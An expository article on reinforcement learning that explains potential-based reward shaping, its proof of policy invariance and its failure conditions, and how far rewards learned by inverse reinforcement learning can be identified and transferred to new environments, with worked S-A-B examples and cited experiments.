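# Reward shaping and the transfer of learned rewards between environments

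## Rewards, environments and what it means to reuse a learned reward

Reward shaping means adding extra terms to a reward function, usually so that a program learns a task faster. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Designers use it to specify the task, for example by giving points for reaching the exit of a maze or a penalty for every second spent inside.

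Some shaping terms can be added to a reward without changing the best behaviour, so a designer can use them to speed up learning. They also make it harder to infer a reward from observed behaviour, because the reward fits that behaviour equally well with or without them. A learned reward can therefore contain unintended shaping. This does no harm while the environment stays the same, but if the environment changes, a new agent trained on the learned reward may do the wrong thing.

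### Markov decision processes

Nearly all work on the subject models an agent and its environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition dynamics T(s'|s,a), which give the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. The chapter also counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and joints. Damage to a robot's leg therefore changes the transition dynamics, just as an icy floor does.

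The S-A-B environment is a working example with three states. In S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. In A and B, both actions lead back to S. The true reward is 0 in S, 1 in A and −1 in B, and γ is 0.9.

A policy, π(a|s), is the probability with which an agent chooses action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by the factor γ:

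G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. An agent that starts in S and always chooses a collects 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, so its return is

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.74.

Always choosing b gives the mirror image, about −4.74.

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy:

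V(s) = E[G | s₀ = s].

The action value is the expected return from taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'), summed over the next states s'.

The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average from that state. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. In the S-A-B environment, that means choosing action a in S, and the choice in A or B makes no difference.

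| State | Reward | a leads to | b leads to | Value under the optimal policy | Advantage of a | Advantage of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | A | B | 4.74 | 0 | −1.80 |
| A | 1 | S | S | 5.26 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | S | S | 3.26 | 0 | 0 |

B's value is well above zero although its reward is negative, because an agent in B goes straight back to S and does well from then on. For the same reason, one wrong choice in S lowers the agent's return by only 1.80. The agent visits B instead of A and receives 2 points less, and this loss is discounted because it comes one step later. Much of the trouble with learned rewards comes from mistaking part of a state's value for its reward.

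### What a reward can depend on

The reward in this example depends only on where the agent is, so it is a state-only reward, r(s). The discomfort of a cold room is also state-only, because it is the same whether someone opened a window or the heating failed. A state-action reward, r(s,a), depends also on what the agent does, but not on where the action leads. The price of a lottery ticket is an example, since the buyer pays it whether or not the ticket wins. The prize is a next-state reward, r(s,a,s'), because it depends on the result of the draw.

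Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot has a next-state reward with practical consequences. When its battery is low, the robot can still go searching. If the battery lasts, the reward is the number of cans it expects to find; if the battery dies, someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. A designer could replace the two figures by their average,

r(s,a) = Σ T(s'|s,a) r(s,a,s'),

and the robot's expected return under any policy would be the same. For this reason, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, remark, next-state rewards add no generality so long as the environment is fixed.

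The averaging matters once the environment changes. Say the robot expects to find two cans and the battery lasts nine times in ten. The expected reward for searching is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. With a worn battery that lasts half the time, it is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. The next-state reward is correct in both cases, but the state-action reward of 1.5 is correct only for the original battery, because it was calculated from that battery's transition probabilities.

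When someone specifies a task by hand, the choice among the three forms usually matters little, because extra states can stand in for a missing argument. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the choice matters more when someone learns a reward from data. A learner who considers only rewards of the form r(s) assumes that the true reward has that form, which may be false.

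### Learning the reward from an expert

One reason to learn a reward is that designers often cannot write a good one by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a busy freeway. A designer might reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but this would leave out keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. Drivers do both every day without being able to write down the formula, and there are plenty of recordings of them from which a reward could be learned.

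Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from such recordings, called demonstrations, each a sequence of states and actions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The demonstrated actions should make sense under that reward function. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that connects their work with econometrics, Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that do well at a task. For the second use, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes training a new policy on the recovered reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

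An expert who is always right is awkward to learn from. In the S-A-B environment a perfect expert chooses a in S every time, which reveals that a is better than b and nothing about how much better. Real demonstrators also make mistakes, and under the assumption of a perfect expert a single mistake contradicts the correct reward. Much of the theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises the return plus a bonus for randomising:

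E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + λH(π(·|sₜ)) ) ], where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

H is the entropy of the expert's choice, largest when all actions are equally likely, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the point of it: the bonus lets the model treat a poor action as a random mistake, so that any set of demonstrations has some probability under it. Cao and colleagues derive the resulting policy,

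log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ,

where Q and V now count the future bonuses as well as the rewards. Log-probabilities are thus proportional to advantages. The expert takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes, and as λ shrinks towards zero the expert becomes perfect.

With λ = 1 in the S-A-B environment, the difference between Q(S,a) and Q(S,b) is still 1.8, because the same bonus is available in A and B. The expert chooses a with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.8)), or about 86%, and b with probability about 14%. With λ = 0.1, the expert chooses b about fifteen times in a billion. In A and B, the expert picks each action half the time because neither is better.

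An observer who knows λ and watches for long enough can now work out the figure of 1.8, which was impossible with the perfect expert. But 1.8 is a difference in action values, which combine the immediate reward with the value expected later, so even unlimited data of this kind leaves the reward ambiguous. Cao and colleagues describe separating these two parts as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

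### Reusing the reward in a new environment

Behavioural cloning uses demonstrations more directly, skipping the reward and copying the policy by fitting π(a|s) to the recorded choices. This may be enough if the environment will stay the same. The argument for learning the reward instead is that it describes the goal, whereas a policy describes one way of reaching it from one set of starting conditions. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes in explaining IRL for self-driving cars.

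Suppose the two exits from S are swapped, so that a now leads to B and b to A, but the rewards stay the same. An agent that copied the old expert's best action keeps choosing a, lands in B every second step and collects −4.74, while an agent that has the true reward can solve the problem again, switch to b and collect 4.74.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, produced the same failure in simulation. In one task, a point moves through a small maze to a target, and the experimenters moved the wall between training and testing. The copied policy kept to its old route, which the wall now blocked. In another, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the experimenters then disabled and shrank two of its front legs. The copied policy did not move the ant forward and scored −58.8 on average, against 315.5 for a policy trained on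 the true reward with the damaged body. Much smaller changes can be enough. Arora and Doshi mention that a different level of noise in the transitions can make a learned policy unusable while the reward remains valid.

Economists met the problem earlier. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when regulation changes, so a model fitted to their behaviour under the old regulation will mispredict their behaviour under the new one. A forecaster needs to know what people want, which is the reward, and work out their new behaviour from that.

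Machines typically reuse a learned reward when they move from a controlled setting to an open one. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reward learned from drivers recorded on a closed test track and then used for a car that must drive in city streets. They allow the discount factor and the size of the entropy bonus to change along with the dynamics, though a change in the dynamics alone raises most of the difficulties.

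Transfer, then, means taking a reward r̂ learned under dynamics T, finding the best policy for r̂ under new dynamics T', and judging that policy by the true reward r. The measure is the true return lost:

loss = (best true return possible under T') − (true return under T' of the policy that is best for r̂).

The agent follows the policy that is best under the learned reward, and we measure its loss under the true reward. In the swapped S-A-B environment, choosing action a loses 4.74 − (−4.74) ≈ 9.47, the most an agent starting in S can lose. A learned reward of 5 in A and 0 in B and S differs from the true reward but causes no loss, because the best policy for it still goes to A.

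Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this measure to define transferability. A reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if the loss is at most ε under every member of the set, and exactly transferable if ε is zero. They allow a nonzero ε because a learner with a finite number of demonstrations cannot realistically expect zero loss. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same measure and try to minimize its worst-case value over the set. Both papers include the entropy bonus in a policy's score, whereas the S-A-B figures omit it.

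Comparing r̂ with r directly works badly, as Arora and Doshi explain, because rewards on different scales can have the same best policy, and two rewards that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is no better, since a single state may decide whether the task succeeds. Lost return avoids both problems but requires knowing the true reward. Experimenters therefore usually write a reward themselves, train an artificial expert on it and hide it from the learner, as Fu and colleagues did. When the expert is a human driver, nobody knows the true reward, so lost return cannot be measured.

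## Potential-based shaping and why it leaves the best policy unchanged

A badly chosen bonus can give an agent more reward for some other behaviour than for doing its task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

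*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the problem with a numerical example. The bicycle moves along a row of positions with the goal at one end. Each move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose a designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so a round trip earns 1, and an agent that keeps going back and forth eventually collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, a round trip earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no bonus.

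Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. A potential, Φ, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Potential-based shaping adds

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Ng and colleagues proved that this never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the potential and whatever the transition dynamics. They also proved that no other added term has this property.

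The potential does not have to be sensible. In the S-A-B environment, where the agent should go from S to A and avoid B, let B have a potential of 10 and let S and A have 0. With γ at 0.9, the rewards become:

| Move | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S to B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| A to S | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B to S | −1 | −10 | −11 |

An agent that always chooses b now receives a reward of 9 each time it enters B and a penalty of 11 each time it leaves. Its return is (9 − 0.9 × 11)/0.19 ≈ −4.74, the same as before shaping. Always choosing a still returns 4.74. If the designer had added the reward of 9 without the penalty of 10, always choosing b would have returned (9 − 0.9)/0.19 ≈ 42.6.

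### Why the best policy stays the same

One proof adds up the shaping terms along a run that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later potential. After T steps only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

As T grows, the first part shrinks to zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence this number, because it depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

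Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a loop can earn shaping reward, although it is often said to earn none. With γ at 0.99, an agent that leaves a state with potential −1 and returns six steps later collects about 0.06 from shaping. The total shaping reward over the whole run is still 1, so the loop only brings forward part of what the agent would have received anyway.

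This argument does not use the transition probabilities. The potentials cancel along each individual run because the state the agent enters at one step is the state it leaves at the next, whether it got there by choice, by accident or through a change in the environment. If someone swaps the exits of S, so that a leads to B, the shaped rewards in the table still favour going to A. The guarantee covers all dynamics only because F uses the state actually reached. Replacing Φ(s') with its average under one set of dynamics removes the guarantee for the others.

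A second proof, which Klassen's slides set out, works with action values. Under the optimal policy these satisfy

Q(s,a) = E[ r(s,a,s') + γ max Q(s',a') ],

where the maximum is over the next action a' and the average is over the next state s'. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s') on the right, gives

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s',a') − Φ(s')) ].

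This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q − Φ in place of Q. It has only one solution when γ is below 1, so the action values under the shaped reward are

Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the best action remains the best. In the example, B's value falls from 3.26 to −6.74, but choosing b in S is still 1.80 worse than choosing a.

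The identity also holds for the values of any fixed policy. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return under the shaped reward is therefore also 0.1 short under the true one, which matters because learning programs rarely find the exact optimum. Shaping leaves advantages unchanged, so even an entropy-regularised expert behaves identically with and without it. A reward learned from the expert's behaviour can therefore include shaping that the behaviour does not reveal.

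### Why no other added term is always safe

The other half of the theorem is that, for any shaping term that is not potential-based, there are some dynamics and some reward for which no policy that is optimal with the term is optimal without it. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, reproduces the full statement. The theorem does not imply that every such term changes the best policy in every task.

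A small construction shows why such a case always exists. Suppose first that F gives different bonuses for two actions that lead from s to the same next state. Let both actions lead there with certainty, and let the true reward favour the action with the smaller bonus by half the difference between the bonuses. Adding F then makes the other action the better choice.

Otherwise F depends only on s and s'. Pick any state z. If F came from a potential, its values for moves into z would determine that potential completely:

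Φ(z) = −F(z,z)/(1 − γ) and Φ(s) = γΦ(z) − F(s,z).

If F is not potential-based, then F(s,s') differs from γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for this Φ and some move from s to s'. Let Δ = F(s,s') − (γΦ(s') − Φ(s)). Suppose an agent starting in s can either go straight to z or go to s' first and then to z, where it stays for ever. F adds −Φ(s) to the return on the direct route and −Φ(s) + Δ on the detour. If Δ is positive, suppose the true reward makes the direct route better by Δ/2. The agent should then go straight to z, but with F added it takes the detour. If Δ is negative, the same argument works with a true reward that makes the detour better by |Δ|/2. Minor changes cover the cases in which s, s' and z are not all different.

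A bonus that is harmless in one environment can therefore be harmful in another. Adding 2 whenever the agent chooses a in S is harmless in the original S-A-B environment, because a is already the best action there. After someone swaps the exits, always choosing a returns (2 − 0.9)/0.19 ≈ 5.79 with the bonus, while always choosing b returns 4.74, so the agent now prefers the route through B.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved that partial knowledge of the environment usually does not allow more kinds of bonus. A designer may know, for instance, that an agent on a grid can never jump diagonally. Potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition as long as the environments that remain possible include some in which the agent can control where it goes. Formally, whenever two next states are possible from a state, there must be two different actions that could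 lead to them. Jenner and colleagues also explain the name. In physics, the energy needed to move through a conservative force field depends on the end points and not on the path, and the same is true of the shaping reward along a run of given length.

### Three conditions

The potential must be bounded, meaning its values stay within fixed limits. This is always true when the number of states is finite. But suppose the states are positions 0, 1, 2 and so on along an endless corridor, and Φ(n) = 1/γⁿ. The potential then grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) never disappears for an agent that keeps walking. Shaping adds a total of 0 for walking forever and −1 for standing still at position 0, so the agent would walk even if standing still were better by half a point under the original reward.

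In tasks that end, the potential of the final state must be zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000; the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so the agent prefers the unrewarded state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The cause is again the leftover term, which now depends on where the run ends, and therefore on the agent's actions. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward for the last move, but this creates the same problem with the potentials of the states just before the end. Setting the final potential to zero works because the shaping reward for the last move then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up.

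Even adding the same constant to every reward can break this condition. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding a constant c at each step is the same as shaping with the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. This is harmless in a task that never ends, but if the task ends, the final state would also need that potential, which breaks the condition because it is not zero. For example, an agent that receives an extra point for every step may put off finishing.

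The third condition is that the designer and the agent use the same discount factor. Suppose the shaping term contains γ₁ and the agent discounts by γ₂. Then

γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) = (γ₂Φ(s') − Φ(s)) + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s').

The first part is ordinary potential-based shaping for γ₂ and leaves the best policy unchanged. The remainder, (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'), is an added reward for entering states with a high potential, or a penalty if γ₂ is larger. In the S-A-B example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would get 9 for entering B and lose 0.5 × 11 = 5.5 for leaving, a gain of 3.5 per visit. A visit to A is worth 0.5, so the agent now goes to B, even though the same shaping did not change the best policy at a discount factor of 0.9.

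*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) constructs, for any reward and any two different discount factors, another reward that differs from it only by shaping under the first factor but ranks policies differently under the second. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this happens because shaping moves reward earlier or later in time and compensates the agent for the change in timing. With the wrong discount factor, the compensation is no longer the right amount.

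### How much shaping helps

The theorem shows only that shaping is safe, so Ng and colleagues ran two grid-world experiments to test whether it is also useful. Klassen's slides describe their design. In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. It could try to move north, south, east or west, which succeeded with probability 0.8; otherwise it moved in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of −1, and rewards were not discounted.

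The optimal value of a state in this task is minus the expected number of steps to the goal. Because each attempt makes about 0.8 steps of progress, Ng and colleagues estimated it by

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8,

counting distance in horizontal and vertical steps. A square 18 steps from the goal would have a potential of −22.5. They compared an agent without shaping with agents that used Φ₀ and 0.5Φ₀. The second potential is only half the size it should be, and it tests whether a poor estimate is still worth having. It was: agents learned faster with either potential than with none.

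In the second experiment the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential was

Φ₀(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t,

where n is the number of flags already collected and t is an estimate of the steps the task takes. The 0.5 reflects a guess that the agent is on average halfway to its next target. With two flags in hand, the potential is −t/2. This rough estimate needs no knowledge of where the flags are, and it too sped up learning. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned version.

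Both potentials imitate the optimal value function, V*, and the identity Q' = Q − Φ explains why. If Φ = V*, the value of every state under the shaped reward is zero. The average shaped reward for an action is then

E[ r(s,a,s') + γV*(s') ] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s),

which is the action's advantage. Good actions earn 0 on average and bad ones earn less. In the S-A-B environment the agent would get 0 for choosing a in S and −1.80 for choosing b, so it could find the best policy by looking one step ahead. Of course, anyone who knows V* has already solved the task. In practice a designer can only supply a guess.

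Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that the help consists entirely of a head start. His proof uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated action values. After each move, the program shifts one entry part of the way towards a better estimate, by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a).

Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards and starts from a table Q₀(s,a), while another receives only the true reward but starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). At the first update, the second learner's added Φ terms change its error by γΦ(s') − Φ(s), which is exactly the shaping reward the first learner receives. The two tables therefore change by the same amount, and by induction they continue to do so as long as the learners have the same experiences. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a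 state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values, such as picking the highest, makes the same choice from both.

Poorly chosen initial values can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if they are too low, a learner may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal for the first time. Müller and Kudenko found that even the perfect potential V* does not guarantee fast learning. On a 25-by-25 grid, agents whose action values all started at 1 or all at −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps, while agents that started at zero converged quickly. An agent with initial values that are too high has to try every action before it can recognise a good one, while values that are too low make it stick with whatever it tried first.

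Wiewiora's equivalence is exact only for methods that store values in a table, while most current systems use neural networks. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested neural networks in 160 training runs on two small navigation tasks. The agent saw only a small square of the map in front of it and had to find a gap in a wall in one task and in a line of lava in the other. Touching the lava ended the episode.

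The experiments began with a deliberate repeat of the bicycle mistake. A naive bonus rewarded the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize it for increasing that distance. Stepping back and forth between two squares could then yield up to about 2 in discounted reward, while reaching the goal yielded at most 1. In 20 runs with this bonus, no agent learned either task, and nearly all ended up going in loops. With a potential-based bonus computed from the same distance, agents learned in most runs.

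But the proper potential did not always speed up learning. On the lava task with the wider view, agents without shaping succeeded in 56% of test runs, averaged over all of training. A potential based on straight-line distance gave 45%, a difference well within the noise, and one based on the shortest walkable path gave 84%. The straight line often points across the lava, while the shortest path goes through the gap. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was barely significant in this setting but clearer when the agent had a narrower view.

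On the wall task with the narrower view, the same shortest-path potential hindered learning. Three of ten agents never learned, although all ten learned without shaping. These three went in loops throughout their runs, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not find the cause. They first suspected that the potential, which was negative everywhere, gave the agent a small reward for every step that it delayed. They added a constant to reverse this effect, but two of ten agents still failed.

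The zero potential at the end also had the side effect of rewarding agents for stepping into the lava. From a state with a potential of −0.5, that step gained 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned only about 0.12. The shaping rewards over a whole run add up to the same total however it ends, so they never make dying the best policy, but an agent early in training responds to the immediate reward first. With the wider view, the share of early training runs that ended in lava rose from 23% without shaping to 53% with the straight-line potential. In a simulation this only wastes time, but for a robot learning in the real world it would be a reason to choose the potential more carefully than the theorem requires.

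### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

In 2003, Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan proposed potentials of the form Φ(s,a), which let a designer recommend actions rather than states. The same cancellation gives Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a), but the amount subtracted now differs between actions, so the action with the highest Q' may not be the best. To choose the best action reliably, the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back to Q' before comparing actions. Someone who receives the shaped reward without the potential cannot make that correction.

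Potentials that change during training are less troublesome. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the shaping term is

γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s),

with each potential taken at the time when the agent is in that state. The sum still cancels, down to −Φ₀(s₀). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result: a model that interprets images and text keeps revising the potential throughout training, and the potential of final states stays at zero.

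Bahrpeyma describes how the cancellation can break when a program stores past moves and learns from them again later, as many do. If the program keeps the old potential for the state the agent left but uses a newer one for the state it entered, the terms no longer match. Recomputing both with the current potential avoids this, although the learner's reward then keeps changing.

In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues combined the two extensions, proposing a way to turn any advice into a potential that depends on actions and changes over time. They claimed that the agent would need no correction if the potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, showed that this was wrong because the amount to add back is the current potential, not the initial one. On a two-by-two grid with advice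 that led away from the goal, the original method never settled on the best policy. The corrected method did, but it learned more slowly than an unshaped agent even when the advice was good. Behboudian and colleagues therefore left the reward unchanged, let the advice influence only the choice of actions, and reduced that influence to zero during training.

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to keep curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, from changing the best policy. Their method estimates the value of each action with and without the bonus, and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action is best. They proved that bonuses corrected this way can preserve every optimal policy without being potential-based. They tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game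 in which points are so rare that an agent hardly ever finds any by chance. It beat the raw bonus in this game, while earlier methods with the same aim, including that of Behboudian and colleagues, did not.

This does not contradict the 1999 theorem, because the correction depends on estimated action values, which in turn depend on the environment's transition dynamics. A bonus that Forbes and colleagues have corrected for one environment is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in another, whereas γΦ(s') − Φ(s) leaves it unchanged in both.

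## How much of a reward can be recovered from expert behaviour

Potential-based shaping does not change an expert's behaviour, so a learner who watches the expert in one environment cannot tell the true reward from a shaped version of it, even with unlimited recordings. Cao and colleagues described every state-action reward that explains a given policy, which establishes exactly how much remains unknown.

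They assume that the learner knows the expert's policy and the transition dynamics, both of which can be estimated by counting. The share of visits to s in which the expert chose a approaches π(a|s), and the share of those moves that ended in s' approaches T(s'|s,a). The expert sometimes takes every action, so this works for all states and actions as long as every state can be reached from every other. The learner must also know the discount factor γ and the size λ of the entropy bonus.

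### The rewards that explain a policy

For an entropy-regularised expert, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and the action value Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Combining the two and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s').

The learner knows everything on the right except V, the value function of the unknown reward. The theorem of Cao and colleagues is that the behaviour does not restrict V at all. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward under which π is the expert's policy and v is the value function:

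r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

To check this, take the equation that the values of an entropy-regularised expert must satisfy,

V(s) = λ log Σ exp( (r(s,a) + γE[V(s')])/λ ), summed over the actions a.

With the reward from the theorem and V = v, the exponent becomes log π(a|s) + v(s)/λ. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the right-hand side equals v(s) and v solves the equation. If another solution exceeded v anywhere, then at the state where it did so by the most, the equation would limit the excess to γ times itself, which is impossible because γ is below 1. The same argument rules out a solution that falls below v, so v is the only solution.

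In the S-A-B environment with λ = 1, the expert chooses a in S about 86% of the time. The log-probabilities are −0.15 for a and −1.95 for b in S, and −0.69 for either action in A and B. Three choices of v give three rewards that all explain this behaviour:

| v(S) | v(A) | v(B) | Reward for a in S | Reward for b in S | Reward in A | Reward in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.83 | 9.64 | 7.64 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
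| 8.83 | 9.64 | −2.36 | 0 | 9 | 1 | −11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | −1.95 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The first row is the true reward, and its values are higher than those given earlier because they include the entropy bonuses. The second is the same reward shaped with a potential of 10 in B. In the third, v is zero everywhere and the reward is the log-probability of the action. This reward treats A and B alike and penalises the choice of b itself. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call such a reward myopic in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because an agent can maximise it without looking ahead.

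If v₁ and v₂ produce the rewards r₁ and r₂, and Φ = v₁ − v₂, then

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping, averaged over the next state. All the rewards that explain the behaviour are therefore shaped versions of one another, and the recordings contain no information about which one is the original.

### Counting the unknowns

Counting also gives the size of the ambiguity. With n states and k actions, a state-action reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities sum to 1, for a total of n(k−1). That leaves n free numbers, which are the values v(s). The S-A-B environment has six rewards, and the policy supplies three numbers. A grid of 100 squares with four possible moves has 400 rewards, and the policy supplies 300 numbers. Giving the expert more actions does not reduce the ambiguity, since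 each one adds as many unknown rewards as new observations.

One of the n free numbers only adds a constant to every reward, which does not change the optimal behaviour in a task that never ends. The other n − 1 make some states or actions look better or worse than they are.

The count does not work for a robot arm, whose joint angles and motor torques can take infinitely many values. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result to such cases for tasks with a fixed number of steps and rewards that may differ from step to step. They proved that two rewards produce the same distribution of runs exactly when they differ by potential-based shaping, again averaged over next states, and by changes to the reward for state-action pairs that the expert has no chance of visiting. In the proof, they treat the difference between the two rewards as a reward itself. The difference is undetectable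 if, under this reward, all the actions the expert takes in a given state are equally good. Shaping terms have this property because their total depends only on the state where the agent starts.

The same test shows when a learner can recover a reward by assuming more about its form. Suppose the learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. The behaviour then determines the weights unless some combination of the features is undetectable. In the S-A-B environment, a learner who assumes a reward of w in A, −w in B and 0 in S can infer that w is 1 from the observed difference of 1.8. The learner could not recover separate weights for A and B, because the agent visits one or the other at every second step whatever it does, so adding the same amount to both leaves its behaviour unchanged. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour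 show that when the weights are recoverable and the assumed form is correct, the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, if errors are counted according to how strongly they affect behaviour.

A deadline can also reduce the ambiguity, provided the reward stays the same at every step. Suppose the S-A-B expert is in S with one move left, and the state reached at the end is worth nothing. Under the true reward, the expert chooses a and b equally often, because there is no time left to collect anything in A or B. Under the myopic reward, the expert would prefer a, and under the reward shaped with a potential of 10 in B, it would almost always choose b for the 9 points. Observing the last move can therefore distinguish three rewards that no amount of data could distinguish without a deadline.

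Cao and colleagues proved that the policy of an expert with a deadline can determine the whole reward up to a constant, extending a result that Kim, Garg, Shiragur and Ermon proved for deterministic environments in 2021. The learner must know what the final state is worth, and the expert's actions must allow enough variety in how long the agent spends in each state. The S-A-B environment fails the second condition because the agent alternates between S and the other two states whatever it does, so the learner cannot compare the reward in S with the rewards elsewhere.

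### What a perfect expert reveals

A perfect expert's behaviour reveals at most which actions are best, and sometimes less. If every action earns the same reward, every action is optimal, so a constant reward explains any behaviour. Skalse and colleagues exclude this explanation by assuming that the expert sometimes takes each of the optimal actions, so any action the expert never takes must be worse than those it does take.

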